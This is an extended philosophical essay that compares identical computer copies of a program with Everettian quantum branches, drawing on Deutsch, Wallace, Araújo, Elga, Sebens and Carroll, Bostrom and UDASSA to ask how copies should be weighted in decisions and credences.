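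This proof also works when seven machines get one sum and five another, where halving is impossible. More importantly, it doesn't need the rule that corresponds to Wallace's diachronic consistency, so critics can't avoid the conclusion about twelve machines by objecting to that axiom.

### Counting machines and counting states

The argument that Deutsch and Wallace use against counting branches leads to a counting rule when applied to identical computers. The rule weights each payment by the share of computers that receive it.

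In Wallace's planning argument, an idle measurement by the winner turns one rewarded branch out of two into two out of three. The operator can imitate this by showing a blue light to four of the eight rewarded machines and a green light to the other four. This splits the one rewarded computational state into two, so two states out of three are now rewarded. A rule that gave each state equal weight would raise the value of the game from £5 to £6.67, although nobody has received anything extra. But eight of the twelve machines hold the reward both before and after the lights come on. The planning argument is therefore an objection to counting distinct states, but not to counting machines.

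A share of the machines behaves like a branch weight in that, however often a group divides, the shares of its parts add up to the group's share. This works because all twelve machines exist from the start and only come to differ later. Araújo makes the same point about quantum branching, which adds no particles or energy to the world and leaves the total weight unchanged.

The rule that equal parts count equally applies to both computers and quantum branches, but the squares in the Born rule do not carry over to computers. Araújo proves his theorem for any theory in which each outcome has a coefficient, and the weights depend on how the coefficients divide. Suppose that two outcomes have coefficients 1 and 2. If these are numbers of machines, the second outcome divides into two parts of size 1, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. If they are amplitudes, the second outcome divides into four parts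 of size 1, because the squares of amplitudes add up, so the weights are 1/5 and 4/5.

They also differ in what justifies the division. For machines, Araújo needs only the premise that relabelling a group of two as two groups of one makes no difference, whereas for measurements he relies on the equivalence of different devices. Stern and Gerlach first measured the spin of silver atoms by collecting them on a glass plate, which records many positions on each side. A later detector uses a single hot wire, which an atom either hits or misses. Physicists accept both as measurements of the same two-valued quantity, so Araújo takes the number of recorded positions to be irrelevant.

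### When the number of machines grows

Making a new machine is different from letting existing machines diverge. Araújo shows this with a simulated world from Adrian Kent's *One world versus many*. When an inhabitant presses a button, the computer replaces the current simulation with a stated number of successors for each outcome. Suppose it makes one successor for each of two outcomes, and the inhabitant who sees outcome 2 presses the button again. Only one of the three resulting simulations had outcome 1 on the first press, so that outcome has a share of 1/3. If Alice instead measures a particle with equal amplitudes and repeats the measurement only after outcome 2, the branch with outcome 1 on the first measurement has weight 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

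Araújo then reverses the simulation so that it starts with four identical worlds. The computer writes outcome 1 into two of them and outcome 2 into the other two. At the second press, it divides only the pair with outcome 2. The shares of worlds are now 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as the branch weights. Twelve machines that start identical and diverge in this way would divide into groups of six, three and three.

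The same difference affects the operator's games. Suppose six of twelve machines get £10, and the operator then copies each of those six, along with its £10, onto a new machine. Twelve of the eighteen machines now hold £10, so the game is worth £6.67 when measured by shares. But under the substitution rule the value stays at £5, because each rewarded program has £10 whether or not it has a duplicate. This conflict can't arise with a fixed number of machines, because the side bet in the eight-and-four game rearranges payments among machines that already exist.

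Araújo resolves the conflict by keeping the shares and giving up substitution wherever the number of worlds grows. Suppose one game gives r₁ to one successor and r₂ to another, while a second game gives r₁ to one successor and r₂ to two. He thinks an agent should certainly not be indifferent between them. He proves substitution as a theorem for quantum branching and for his reversed simulation. When copying is repeated, it becomes important to know whether an agent can plan consistently without substitution.

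Growth in the number of successors causes less trouble when the program is copied only once. Araújo's theorem covers one press of the button and weights each outcome by its share of the successors, so a program with one successor in a blue room and one in a green room should weight them equally. But the theorem assumes that a game paying £10 to every successor is worth £10, however many successors there are. If twelve machines are already running, this only requires the program to be indifferent to whether they come to differ. If the operator makes new machines, the program must also be indifferent to having more successors.

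Araújo admits that an agent might be reluctant to branch. Such an agent would pay less than £10 to play this game and want more than £10 to offer it to someone else, so the game would have no fair price. He calls this reluctance irrational, especially where branching is everywhere and so can't be avoided. That last reason doesn't apply to a program whose operator can decide not to copy it.

The premise also limits what the result shows about value. If every machine gets £10, the value is £10 whether there are six machines or twelve. The derivation compares ways of distributing rewards among a given set of copies, and does not establish whether a larger set of rewarded copies is better than a smaller one.

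### Swapping equal machines

Both derivations depend on symmetry. Without it, the program could value every six-and-six game at whatever the first six machines receive and still satisfy weak additivity and the zero-sum rule. So we need a reason to think it doesn't matter which six machines get the money.

Wallace's argument for equal amplitudes suggests a similar argument for identical computers. Six machines are on a left-hand shelf and six are on a right-hand shelf. In game A the left-hand machines get £10, and in game B the right-hand ones do. The results are physically different, but after game A the operator can move each machine to the other shelf. If all twelve are the same make, this produces the same state as game B, apart from microscopic details that nobody cares about.

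Suppose that no copy minds being moved. By diachronic consistency, the program should be indifferent in advance between A alone and A followed by the swap. By state supervenience, it should be indifferent between A followed by the swap and B. It should therefore value A and B equally. Wallace uses the same axioms for branches, except that he assumes indifference to branching rather than to being moved. Jansson's objection to state supervenience applies here too, since A and B reach the final state by different routes.

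The swap argument fails if the machines differ, as it does for Alice when her amplitudes are unequal. Suppose each left-hand machine contains twice as much circuitry as a right-hand one. After game A and the swap, the money is with six large machines on the right, but after game B it is with six small ones. Because these states differ, nothing so far rules out giving the larger machines more weight.

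But the operator could leave the machines where they are and swap the contents of their memories over a cable. The rewarded programs would then be running on the small machines, as they are after game B. If the programs don't mind this either, even unequal machines must get equal weight. Alice's successors, by contrast, cannot move a prize from a heavier branch to a lighter one. Someone who wants to weight copies by hardware must therefore explain why a program should care which machine it moves to. One possible explanation is that swapping memories ends one physical run and starts another, while moving a machine across a room does not.

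A deeper difficulty also affects machines of the same make. Wallace explains why Deutsch's proof doesn't work in the de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which particles always have definite positions in addition to the quantum state. Suppose the state gives equal amplitudes to a particle being at x and at −x. A reflection about the midpoint leaves the state unchanged but moves the particle, which is at one place or the other. An agent who knew the particle's position would have a good reason to prefer one bet to the other.

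Each of the twelve copies likewise runs on a particular machine, though it cannot tell which. For a copy that cares about its own account, this location can play the same role as the particle's position. A copy on machine 3 does better when machine 3 gets the money, so a swap that preserves the overall pattern may leave that copy worse off. If the copy regards all twelve locations as equally likely, it will weight payments by their shares. But then the derivation assumes the equal probabilities it was supposed to produce. Wallace notes the same problem with assuming even odds for the particle's position.

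Alice is in a better position before her measurement, because there is only one of her and no hidden fact about which one she is. Araújo similarly holds that, in a world with a single outcome, symmetry can fix probabilities only for an agent who lacks some knowledge, whereas a branching agent can know everything and still find the situation symmetrical. Each of the twelve copies knows the operator's whole list but doesn't know which copy it is. The total number of copies stays fixed only because they all exist in advance, which is also why each already has a location.

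A defender of the argument can reply that the program should choose as if for all twelve machines, because nothing in its memory or aims picks out machine 3 and all twelve copies will make the same decision. The swap then gives it no reason to favour either shelf. This principle about how a program should care for its copies is plausible, but it isn't one of Deutsch's rules.

### Whole machines and continuous amplitudes

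With twelve machines, a payment can have a weight of 8/12 or 9/12, but nothing in between. Amplitudes vary continuously, so Deutsch's proof needs two further stages, one for irrational weights and one for complex amplitudes. The proof for machines is shorter because it needs neither stage, and Araújo's theorem for simulated worlds doesn't involve taking limits.

It also makes the result weaker in one respect. In Wallace's theorem, Alice can measure how much she wants any reward by comparing it with a better one on a branch whose weight she can adjust as finely as she likes. The program can only adjust in steps of one machine. Suppose it prefers a modest reward for all twelve machines to the best reward for three, but prefers the best reward for four to the modest reward for all twelve. The modest reward then has a utility between 1/4 and 1/3 that of the best. Other choices can narrow this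 range. For example, choosing between the modest reward for eleven machines and the best for three shows whether the fraction is above or below 3/11. But twelve machines allow only finitely many such comparisons.

A fixed stock of machines also allows only a limited number of divisions. The operator has to start with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, machines to repeat a two-to-one division ten times, splitting every group each time. About 82 per cent of them would end up with between five and eight rewards out of ten, so the records on most machines would roughly fit a weight of 2/3. Araújo proves the general result that, over a long series, most worlds record frequencies close to the shares, and he concedes that his simulations need exponentially many worlds. Twelve machines can't complete a second round of exact two-to-one divisions, because eight is not divisible by three. Once every group is down to a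 single machine, the operator can give the program further successors only by building more machines, so the total no longer stays fixed.

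## The view that copies are counted and only branches are weighted

The games with twelve machines use the same argument for computers and branches. On a more cautious view, identical copies still get equal weight and branches are still weighted by squared amplitude, but adding a copy is not like adding a branch. If an operator makes an extra copy of the program in the blue room, the program should become more confident that it is in the blue room, but Alice should not become more confident of "up" if a physicist makes an idle measurement in her "up" branch. The best argument for this view concerns belief rather than preference, and its classical half starts with a thought experiment about a villain on the Moon.

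### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is plotting to destroy the Earth from his lunar base when he learns that philosophers on Earth have built a perfect replica of the base, with a duplicate of him inside. The two men have the same apparent memories and see the same surroundings. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil.

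Elga supports this with a coin toss. Suppose researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Both men will wake however the coin lands. Let p be the waking man's credence that he is Al. The toss is independent of who he is, so he should give 0.1 × p to "heads, and I am Al" and 0.9 × (1 − p) to "tails, and I am the duplicate".

Now change the story. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake only Al, and if it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. The other man stays in a coma. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent. But only two possibilities remain, "heads, and I am Al" and "tails, and I am the duplicate", so their credences must stand in the ratio 1 to 9. Elga thinks they must stand in the same ratio in the first story, where the man merely has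 two further possibilities to consider. This gives

0.1 × p : 0.9 × (1 − p) = 1 : 9

and so p = 1 − p, which makes p one half.

Brian Weatherson objects that Elga's argument confuses risk with uncertainty. A gambler who knows the odds faces a risk and should have a precise credence, but a man who has no idea whether he is Al faces uncertainty and may not need one. In the coma story, the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so if his credence in being Al is indefinite, his credence in heads may become indefinite too. The argument may also be circular. Somebody who started out nearly certain of being Al would treat waking up as evidence for heads. To deny that waking up is evidence, Elga seems to have to assume that the man had no more reason to expect one waking than the other, which is close to what he wants to prove.

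These objections weaken the proof more than the conclusion. Neither gives Dr. Evil a reason to favour the Moon.

### Sebens and Carroll's principle

Elga assumes that an unrelated coin toss doesn't affect who the waking man should think he is. Sebens and Carroll generalize this into the epistemic separability principle. Dr. Evil doesn't need to know what is happening in the Earth's core or on Neptune to decide how likely it is that he is on the Moon. Neptune matters only if it contains another replica with another duplicate of him, because then he might be there.

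More exactly, under the principle, the credence an agent should give to being in a particular part of the universe that contains an observer in her internal state depends only on the states of all such parts. It is the same in any universe that contains those parts in the same states and has no other observers in her internal state.

This doesn't yet imply that Dr. Evil's credence should be one half. He could be 90 per cent confident that he is on the Moon, as long as nothing that happened on Neptune would change his confidence. Sebens and Carroll therefore strengthen the principle by adding that it also doesn't matter where or when each part exists. Dr. Evil's credence should be the same whether the philosophers built the replica in Japan or on Mars, or will build it next week.

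Let p be his credence that he is in the original laboratory, on the Moon. Suppose the original and the replica on Earth trade places. By the stronger principle, his credence that he is in the original is still p, though it is now on Earth. But the laboratories are physically identical, so the exchange leaves the universe exactly as it was. His credence that he is in the laboratory on Earth must therefore have been p before the exchange too. The two credences are equal, so each is one half. Exchanging laboratories in pairs gives equal credences for any number of duplicates.

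The same proof applies to two machines of the same make that run the same program. The earlier swap argument for machines was about preferences, so a copy could object that it already had a location and cared which shelf got the money. That objection does not undermine this proof, because the credence measures the copy's ignorance of its location.

The proof requires the copies to be physically identical, whereas Elga's argument requires only that they have the same evidence. If one machine has twice as much circuitry as the other, exchanging them changes the universe, so the stronger principle no longer makes the credences equal. Anyone who wants to count physically different machines equally needs Elga's argument or another one.

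### Why an extra branch is not an extra copy

Suppose Alice measures a particle with equal amplitudes for "up" and "down" but hasn't yet looked at her detector. In another room, Bob measures a second particle only if Alice's detector reads "up". Pretend that branches have a definite number. Before Bob's measurement there is one "up" branch and one "down" branch, and afterwards there are two "up" branches and one "down". If Alice counts branches, her credence in "down" must fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing has happened to her, her particle or her detector.

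Sebens and Carroll hold that when any part of the universe branches, all of it does, so quantum events in the Andromeda galaxy are constantly splitting observers on Earth. If an observer assigns probabilities by counting branches, her beliefs about a detector on her own bench could then depend on what is happening in Andromeda.

Classical duplicates don't multiply in this way. To make a third Dr. Evil, somebody has to assemble a third body. Dr. Evil must then add that body's location to the places where he might be, so the separability principle allows his credences to change. For Alice, Sebens and Carroll use a version of the principle for measurements, under which her credences about a detector's reading should depend only on the joint state of herself and that detector.

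Physicists describe the state of part of a larger quantum system by a reduced density matrix. After decoherence, this matrix is in effect a list of the part's conditions on different branches, with their weights. For the particle with amplitudes √(2/3) and √(1/3), the list for Alice and her detector has two entries: "Alice hasn't looked, detector reads up" with weight 2/3, and "Alice hasn't looked, detector reads down" with weight 1/3. The list omits everything else, including how many branches make up each entry.

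To show that Alice's credences must match these weights, Sebens and Carroll add two more displays, which show playing-card suits. They compare two ways of wiring the displays, each of which produces three branches with amplitude √(1/3):

| Wiring | Branch | Detector | Second display | Third display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | up | diamond | club |
| First | 2 | up | heart | spade |
| First | 3 | down | heart | club |
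| Second | 1 | up | heart | club |
| Second | 2 | up | heart | club |
| Second | 3 | down | diamond | spade |

For Alice and the detector alone, "up" has weight 2/3 and "down" has weight 1/3 under both wirings, so her credence in "down" must have the same value, q, under both. For Alice and the second display alone, "diamond" has weight 1/3 under both wirings, so her credence in "diamond" must also be the same under both. Under the second wiring, the diamond appears exactly where the detector reads "down", so this credence is also q. The same reasoning applies to "spade" on the third display.

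Under the first wiring, Alice therefore gives the same credence, q, to "down", "diamond" and "spade". Each of these picks out one of the three branches, so q is 1/3 and her credence in "up" is 2/3. Since only the joint state of Alice and the detector matters, she should have the same credences when the extra displays aren't connected. Sebens and Carroll extend the proof to any number of branches with rational weights, and they assume continuity to cover irrational weights.

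The step from two branches to three has no classical counterpart. The extra displays split one "up" branch into two, which on Sebens and Carroll's picture turns two Alices into three, but the state of Alice and the detector stays the same. An operator cannot add a copy of a program without changing the state of the machines. If he copies the program in the blue room onto a third machine of the same make, there are three machines instead of two, the exchange argument gives each 1/3, and the program's credence in blue rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

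Branches also differ from machines in that a branch's weight is part of the description of its state, since one could not reconstruct the state of the universe without it. Branches with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 are therefore not physically identical, and exchanging them would change the universe, unlike exchanging two machines of the same make.

### Doubts about the quantum half

The general principle applies only if no duplicates appear outside the listed parts, but the derivation for branches lets extra Alices appear. Richard Dawid and Simon Friederich argue that the quantum version is therefore not a special case of the general principle, and that our only reason to believe it is the success of quantum mechanics, including the Born rule. If they are right, the quantum version can't be used to derive the Born rule.

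Sebens and Carroll partly anticipate this. They explain that without its restriction, the general principle would require Dr. Evil to keep his old credences when a third laboratory appeared, leaving none for the third. Alice's case avoids this problem because when her "up" branch divides, the new branches can share its credence of 2/3. But they admit that this doesn't fully vindicate the principle, since the change in the quantum state might turn out to be relevant, and they call their derivation provisional. That seems right, because although they have shown that weighting branches avoids absurd dependence on distant events, which is a good reason to prefer it to counting, someone could accept that dependence without contradicting herself.

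Adrian Kent has questioned whether self-locating uncertainty in the universal quantum state makes sense. One can write the state before Alice looks as a single Alice next to a detector that has branched, or as two branches that each contain an Alice, and the two expressions are mathematically equal. In the first picture, Alice doesn't split until the result affects her, so there are never two Alices in the same state who can each wonder which branch she is on. Sebens and Carroll report that Wallace favours a version of the first picture and that Lev Vaidman, who proposed this kind of uncertainty before they did, favours the second.

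They choose the second because the first makes branching depend on how we divide the world into systems. On the first, a small piece of the detector that the result hasn't affected has branched if we regard it as part of the detector, but not if we regard it as a separate system. They add that Alice is allowed to distinguish her two later selves before they diverge, but this shows only that she may assign the credences. The classical half of the view is better supported here because machines don't raise the problem, since two machines are two whether or not their programs have noticed any difference.

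Another worry is that the reduced density matrix is usually treated as the state of a part because it gives the correct statistics for measurements on that part, and those statistics come from the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll offer a reason that doesn't mention probability. They say the descriptions of the parts, together with facts about how the parts are connected, should fix the state of the whole, and the description of an isolated part should determine how that part evolves. The reduced density matrix meets both conditions, but they haven't shown that it is the only description that does, so a rival description that includes more about the branches remains possible.

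Kelvin McQueen and Vaidman defend the same kind of uncertainty from different premises. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, describes two of them: measurements at two physically identical locations must yield the same results, and what an observer experiences in a region depends only on the physical description of that region. The second premise plays much the same role as separability, but it is based on locality in physics rather than on a rule about belief. McQueen and Vaidman also address the worry that an observer on an atypical branch would see frequencies that conflict with the Born rule. They point out that she could still check the rule against other phenomena that depend on it, such as rates of nuclear decay or the colour of the sky.

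Ridley objects that the symmetry argument relies on empirical facts that the basic postulates of quantum mechanics don't contain. The argument is also not general, because outcomes with equal amplitudes usually don't correspond to interchangeable locations. He also objects more broadly to Sebens and Carroll, and to Deutsch and Wallace, that rules of rationality can't explain a physical law, because nature doesn't depend on what anyone calls rational. This would be decisive if the derivations aimed to explain what produces the weights. But Sebens and Carroll make the weaker claim that probabilities are degrees of belief that the physical state makes rational, and are not part of the laws.

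### From belief to planning

All these credences apply after the split, but Alice and the program must plan before it, when they know exactly what will happen. Sebens and Carroll suggest that Alice should bet as her successors will wish she had. Suppose a bet on a particle with equal amplitudes costs $20 and pays $50 if the result is "down". Before they look, both successors will give "down" a credence of one half, so the bet will have an expected net gain of $5 for each of them, and Alice should accept it.

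This works only if each successor cares about her own winnings. If the successors cared about their average wealth, Bob's extra measurement would matter again. Before the measurement, one of two successors gains $30 and the other loses $20, for an average gain of $5. After it, one of three has gained $30 and the other two have each lost $20, for an average loss of about $3.33.

The suggestion also needs a principle that ties present plans to later wishes. Sebens and Carroll admit that they don't have a satisfactory one, and the Dr. Evil case shows why it is hard to find. Before the duplication, Dr. Evil can accept a bet that will pay Dr. Evil $100 and cost the duplicate $300, because the duplicate doesn't exist yet and he is certain that he is Dr. Evil. Afterwards, each man can accept a second bet that pays the duplicate $200 and costs Dr. Evil $200, because the bet is fair if he thinks he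 is equally likely to be either man. After both bets, each man is $100 poorer.

Sebens and Carroll think equal credence is reasonable here, so they conclude that a guaranteed loss of this kind doesn't prove irrationality. For the same reason, they reject diachronic consistency as an argument against counting branches. Anyone who holds that copies should be counted and branches weighted can follow them, but must then give up the planning argument that Wallace uses against counting branches. One could instead object to the first bet. Dr. Evil takes it only because he is indifferent to a man who will soon have all his memories, and he would refuse it if he cared equally about both men. But this objection relies on a claim about care, which the separability principle doesn't support.

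### Branching without amplitudes

Wallace's symmetry argument requires all the outcomes to occur, and he knows of no analogue for it outside a branching universe. Copying the program looks like a good candidate. Before noon there is only one program, it will have a successor in each room, and no hidden fact makes one of them the real outcome.

Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, asks what would happen if branching had nothing to do with quantum mechanics. He never published the paper, and according to a note at its head, readers should not assume that he still endorses it. The simplest universe he considers is a tree of states that split from time to time. It has a definite number of branches, which have no weights or amplitudes.

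Suppose that this universe splits only once. An atom decays on one branch and not on the other, and an agent can bet on either outcome. If the process that pays her also erases every trace of the decay and of her choice, both bets lead to the same future, with one successor who has the money and one who doesn't. As in the proof for equal amplitudes, she must be indifferent between the bets, so she in effect gives each branch a probability of 1/2. With N branches she must give each 1/N. This equal weighting follows from the same kind of axioms that give Alice 2/3 and 1/3, without assuming that equal treatment is fair.

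Wallace's derivation strongly supports counting for a program that an operator copies once. But it uses indifference to branching, and it fails when the tree branches again. Suppose a coin toss splits the universe into heads and tails, and a second toss splits only the heads branch. The first split gives heads a probability of 1/2, whereas a single three-way split with two branches labelled heads gives 2/3. After erasure the two universes are the same, so the agent should value a bet on heads equally in both, but these probabilities give the bet different values. Wallace concludes that no rational strategy exists in a universe of this kind where splitting is common.

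He next gives every branch a weight and requires the weights of later branches to add up to the weight of the branch they came from. This removes the contradiction, since heads can have weight 1/2 and its two parts 1/4 each. But he finds it hard to say why anyone should care about the weights. If a detector had a dial that displayed the weight of one's branch, none of the agent's successors would mind what it read, because the weight has no bearing on anything they want. If they don't care, it is puzzling that she should care on their behalf.

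In the last kind of universe, which includes the quantum one, branches are only an approximate description of something deeper, and there is no definite number of them. A dial is impossible there too, because the agent isn't on a single branch with a single weight. Wallace argues that both difficulties disappear only in this kind of universe.

The comparison with his trees is loose, because copies of a program remain in one universe and can affect each other. But shares of a fixed stock of machines add up as his weights do, and they raise the puzzle about the dial. A copy could read in the operator's log how many other machines are in its state, but nothing it wants for itself has to depend on that number. Newly made copies resemble the simplest tree, and the obvious way to avoid the contradiction in their case is to let the program care how many successors it has.

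Wallace believes that one can close this escape but leaves the proof to the reader. He argues that nobody could keep track of constant branching, and that nobody could work out an act's value if they had to account for all the branching until the end of time. Both arguments assume that branching never stops, so neither applies to a program that will be copied once, at noon, by an operator who keeps a log.

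## The view that copies carry weight by degree or none at all

An operator who keeps a log can count machines, but to count copies he must also know how many runs of the program each machine performs, and that number may be indefinite. Wallace argues against counting branches partly because they have no definite number. If copies have no definite number either, the same objection applies to the counting rule for programs, even when a program is copied only once.

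### Sawn dominoes and thick wires

Rows of falling dominoes can carry signals and combine them, so a large enough field of dominoes could in principle run any program. Suppose one such field runs our program. A carpenter then saws every domino in two from top to bottom, along the direction of the row, and leaves the halves standing side by side. On the next run, the left halves knock each other over in the same pattern as before, and so do the right halves. Either set would run the program without the other.

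If there are now two copies, it is hard to say what the carpenter did to make the second, since the left and right halves were there before he started and moved in the same way. If there were two copies all along, then by the same reasoning we could have drawn ninety-nine imaginary lines through each domino instead of one and found a hundred copies in the uncut set. If there is still only one, carrying the right halves into the next room shouldn't produce a second, and it is unclear why the operator produced one at noon.

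The same puzzle arises for electronics. *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* describes a computer printed on a flat sheet. Gluing two such sheets face to face, one the mirror image of the other, makes one thicker computer, and peeling them apart makes two thin ones. Anyone who thinks that peeling creates a copy has to decide when the layers count as separate. The layers might touch without exchanging any current. Two machines in different buildings might compare their states every second and shut down if they ever disagreed, which they never do. It would be strange if this comparison turned two copies into one, but it is hard to say why gluing should do so if the comparison doesn't.

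For machines of the same make, the problem is milder than for branches, where a finer description can change even the ratio of "up" to "down". If we decide that each of twelve equal machines contains a hundred copies, the eight rewarded machines contain 800 copies and the other four contain 400, so the rewarded share is still 2/3. The program can plan by that share without knowing the true number of copies. But if the machines differ in thickness or are partly joined, the share can depend on how we count.

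### If identical copies add nothing

Some people conclude from the dominoes that the number of identical copies isn't a real fact, so nothing can depend on it. On this view, if the same conscious state occurs in several places, there is only one experience, pleasant or painful. Rewarding eight of the twelve computers is therefore worth no more than rewarding six, provided the rewarded machines stay identical. Dr. Evil also can't sensibly ask whether he is the man on the Moon or the duplicate, because his conscious state occurs in both places.

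Once the copies diverge, the view must assign weights to two distinct states. If it weights every distinct state equally, the operator can raise the value of a game by showing the winners lights of different colours, because this creates more winning states. A defender can avoid this result by denying that self-interest makes sense for an agent that is about to diverge. That position is consistent, but it gives the program no guidance for its choice at noon.

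The view also makes it harder to explain probability in the many-worlds interpretation. Sebens and Carroll place Alice's uncertainty in the moment when two Alices share one internal state. If identical Alices have only one experience between them, neither can be separately uncertain about where she is. The uncertainty could start later if the detector showed one of two unfamiliar symbols, so that the Alices saw different things but neither yet knew what her symbol meant. Each could then be uncertain about which branch she is on. But the derivation also requires her credences to stay the same when extra displays multiply the Alices, and someone who thinks that distinct conscious states are what count has a reason to reject that step.

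In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls this view Unification and defends its rival, Duplication, on which two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences. His ethical argument against Unification considers someone about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely. Chance processes would then almost certainly produce every possible brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause or prevent an experience.

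An Everettian can reach this conclusion without assuming an infinite universe. If someone fills a computer's memory with random bits from a quantum source and runs the result, every program that fits in the memory runs on some branch, including every conscious one.

Bruno Marchal (2008), replying on a mailing list, calls the ethical argument wishful thinking. He is right that a theory can have dreadful ethical consequences and still be true. He adds that ethics survives because experiences belong to histories that are relatively rare or common. But "rare" and "common" describe quantities, so this defence of Unification needs a measure of how much of an experience there is.

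Bostrom's argument from evidence is harder to dismiss. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a universe that contains every possible observation, some observers read 3.1 by chance. Our reading still supports 2.7, because readings of 2.7 are far more common if that is the true temperature. Under Unification, though, each precise experience exists only once whatever the temperature is. There might be more possible ways of seeing "2.7" than of seeing "3.1", but neither number depends on the true temperature. We could therefore learn nothing about the temperature by measuring it.

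Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification in print, Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps a small part of one for the matching part of the other, and repeats this until all the matter has changed places. If you start out as one of the brains, no single swap moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that each brain has its own experience at every moment, so the number of experiences doesn't depend on which person went where.

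These arguments give good reason to think that the amount of an experience can vary, but they don't show that it has to be a whole number.

### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom assumes that a suitable program would be conscious and asks when one computer becomes two. In his thought experiment, every component is split in three steps. For a copper wire, the first step is to imagine a plane along its length that no current happens to cross. The second is to slide a thin insulating sheet into that plane, and the third is to pull the two halves far apart. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and separating circuits that already work independently shouldn't matter either, so Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation is inserted.

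The currents are the same before and after, but the insulation affects what would happen if something went differently. Without it, an obstacle in the upper half of the wire would divert current through the lower half. With it, each half would carry on independently, and the two could process different inputs. An undivided thick wire still carries only one copy. The carpenter did make a second copy, because the left half of a domino can be toppled by itself only after the sawing.

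This gives a reason for the sawing to matter, but the drawback is that a safety device could affect how much pain there is in the room without ever activating. Two machines that would shut down on any mismatch can't carry on independently, so they arguably contain less than two copies' worth of experience even if no mismatch ever occurs.

Insulation can also be incomplete. If an engineer insulates one component at a time, the first few duplicated parts are too simple to support any experience. Eventually the duplicated stretch is large enough to support a fragment of the experience, and that fragment exists twice while the rest still exists once.

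Alternatively, the engineer can put a leaky sheet through the whole computer, so that each barrier lets a signal across with probability P. When P is 1 there is one computer, and when P is 0 there are two. For values in between, Bostrom considers a run in which no signal crosses, so that the halves behave like separate machines, but only by chance. No part of the experience is better separated than any other, so we can't say that some fragments exist twice and others once.

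Bostrom argues that the same difficulty arises for a single computer. Suppose each of its logic gates gives the correct output 99 per cent of the time, and on one run they all happen to be correct. If we make the gates steadily less reliable until their outputs are pure chance, a faultless run eventually stops being a run of the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that a tiny loss of reliability could remove the whole experience at once, so he concludes that the experience exists to a degree and that a machine might support, for example, 0.85 of a mind. This conclusion applies only if the gates themselves are unreliable. If each gate has a reliable core that a separate chance device sometimes disables, a run in which the devices never act is a full run.

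Bostrom says that a mind with 0.85 of a pain has less pain in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a certain pain than when two people have it. The pain wouldn't feel duller. Some might prefer to call the number of minds indeterminate in such cases, but Bostrom thinks we could then adopt fractions as a more precise version of our concept.

If Bostrom is right, there can be a definite amount of copies without a definite whole number of them, as with branches. But his argument shows only that the amount falls smoothly as the machine's reliability falls. Many curves do that, and he gives no reason to choose one. If a program had one successor on a perfect machine and another on a slightly unreliable one, his argument would show that the first counts for more, but not how much more.

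### Weighting by material

The hardware rule weights each copy by the amount of physical material that runs it, so a machine twice as thick counts twice as much. *Double-thick transistors* gives the best argument for this rule before rejecting it. Two thin computers seem to contain twice as much experience as one. Gluing them together doesn't interrupt what either is doing, so the thick computer should contain as much experience as the two thin ones did. The total weight then stays the same through any gluing, peeling or sawing, much as the weight of a branch stays the same however finely we divide it.

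The essay tests this with a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines how many times an agent faces the same bet. Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin and runs the program on one thin computer if it lands heads and on two if it lands tails. Each copy can buy a ticket that pays £1 on tails. If the ticket costs p, heads produces one loss of p and tails produces two gains of 1 − p. The program breaks even over many tosses when p = 2(1 − p), so it should pay up to 2/3 of a pound.

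If tails produces one double-thick computer instead of two thin ones, there is only one ticket either way, so the break-even price is 50p. But by the hardware rule the program should still pay 67p. If the tails computer were ten times as thick, the program should pay 10/11 of a pound, or about 91p, and would lose an average of 41p per toss.

A defender of the rule can reply that this sum counts the thick computer's winnings only once, but that its £1 does twice as much good if the computer contains twice as much experience. The essay answers that if two people were in a box and you asked how many meals to bring, they would say two. The thick computer runs the same program as the thin one, so it would order the same number of meals. Somebody could program it to give its desires more importance when it is thicker, but they could as easily program it to do so under an unrelated condition, such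 as high tide.

This shows that thickness has no effect on what the program wants unless someone builds that in. It doesn't refute the rule, since a program's requests might not reveal how much experience it has. The rule also doesn't specify what "amount of material" means. Mass, volume and the number of moving electrons give the same relative weights for two chips of the same design but very different ones for a chip and a field of dominoes, and the gluing argument gives no reason to prefer one measure over the others.

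### Weighting by description length

Another formula measures how much information it takes to locate a copy. The theory behind it is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki article *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the theory on a mailing list, and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) adopted it as his model of a world in which everything possible exists.

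The universal distribution assigns each pattern a measure, which is the probability that a general-purpose computer prints the pattern when coin flips determine its program. Coin flips produce any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a pattern whose shortest program has n bits has a measure of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Under the self-selection assumption, an observer should regard their present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, weighted by measure.

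Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that locates the observer in it. Alice's successors all share the first part, and so do the program's copies. Their relative weights therefore depend on the second part, and a copy that takes n bits to locate has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

This works very well for branches with equal amplitudes. If Alice measures three particles in turn, each with equal amplitudes for "up" and "down", there are eight possible sequences of results, each with a branch weight of 1/8. Three bits are enough to locate one of these branches, which matches its weight of 2⁻³. If her successor in that branch then makes an idle measurement with two equal-amplitude results, locating either new branch takes a fourth bit, and each has a weight of 1/16. Their weights still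 add up to 1/8, as the Born rule requires.

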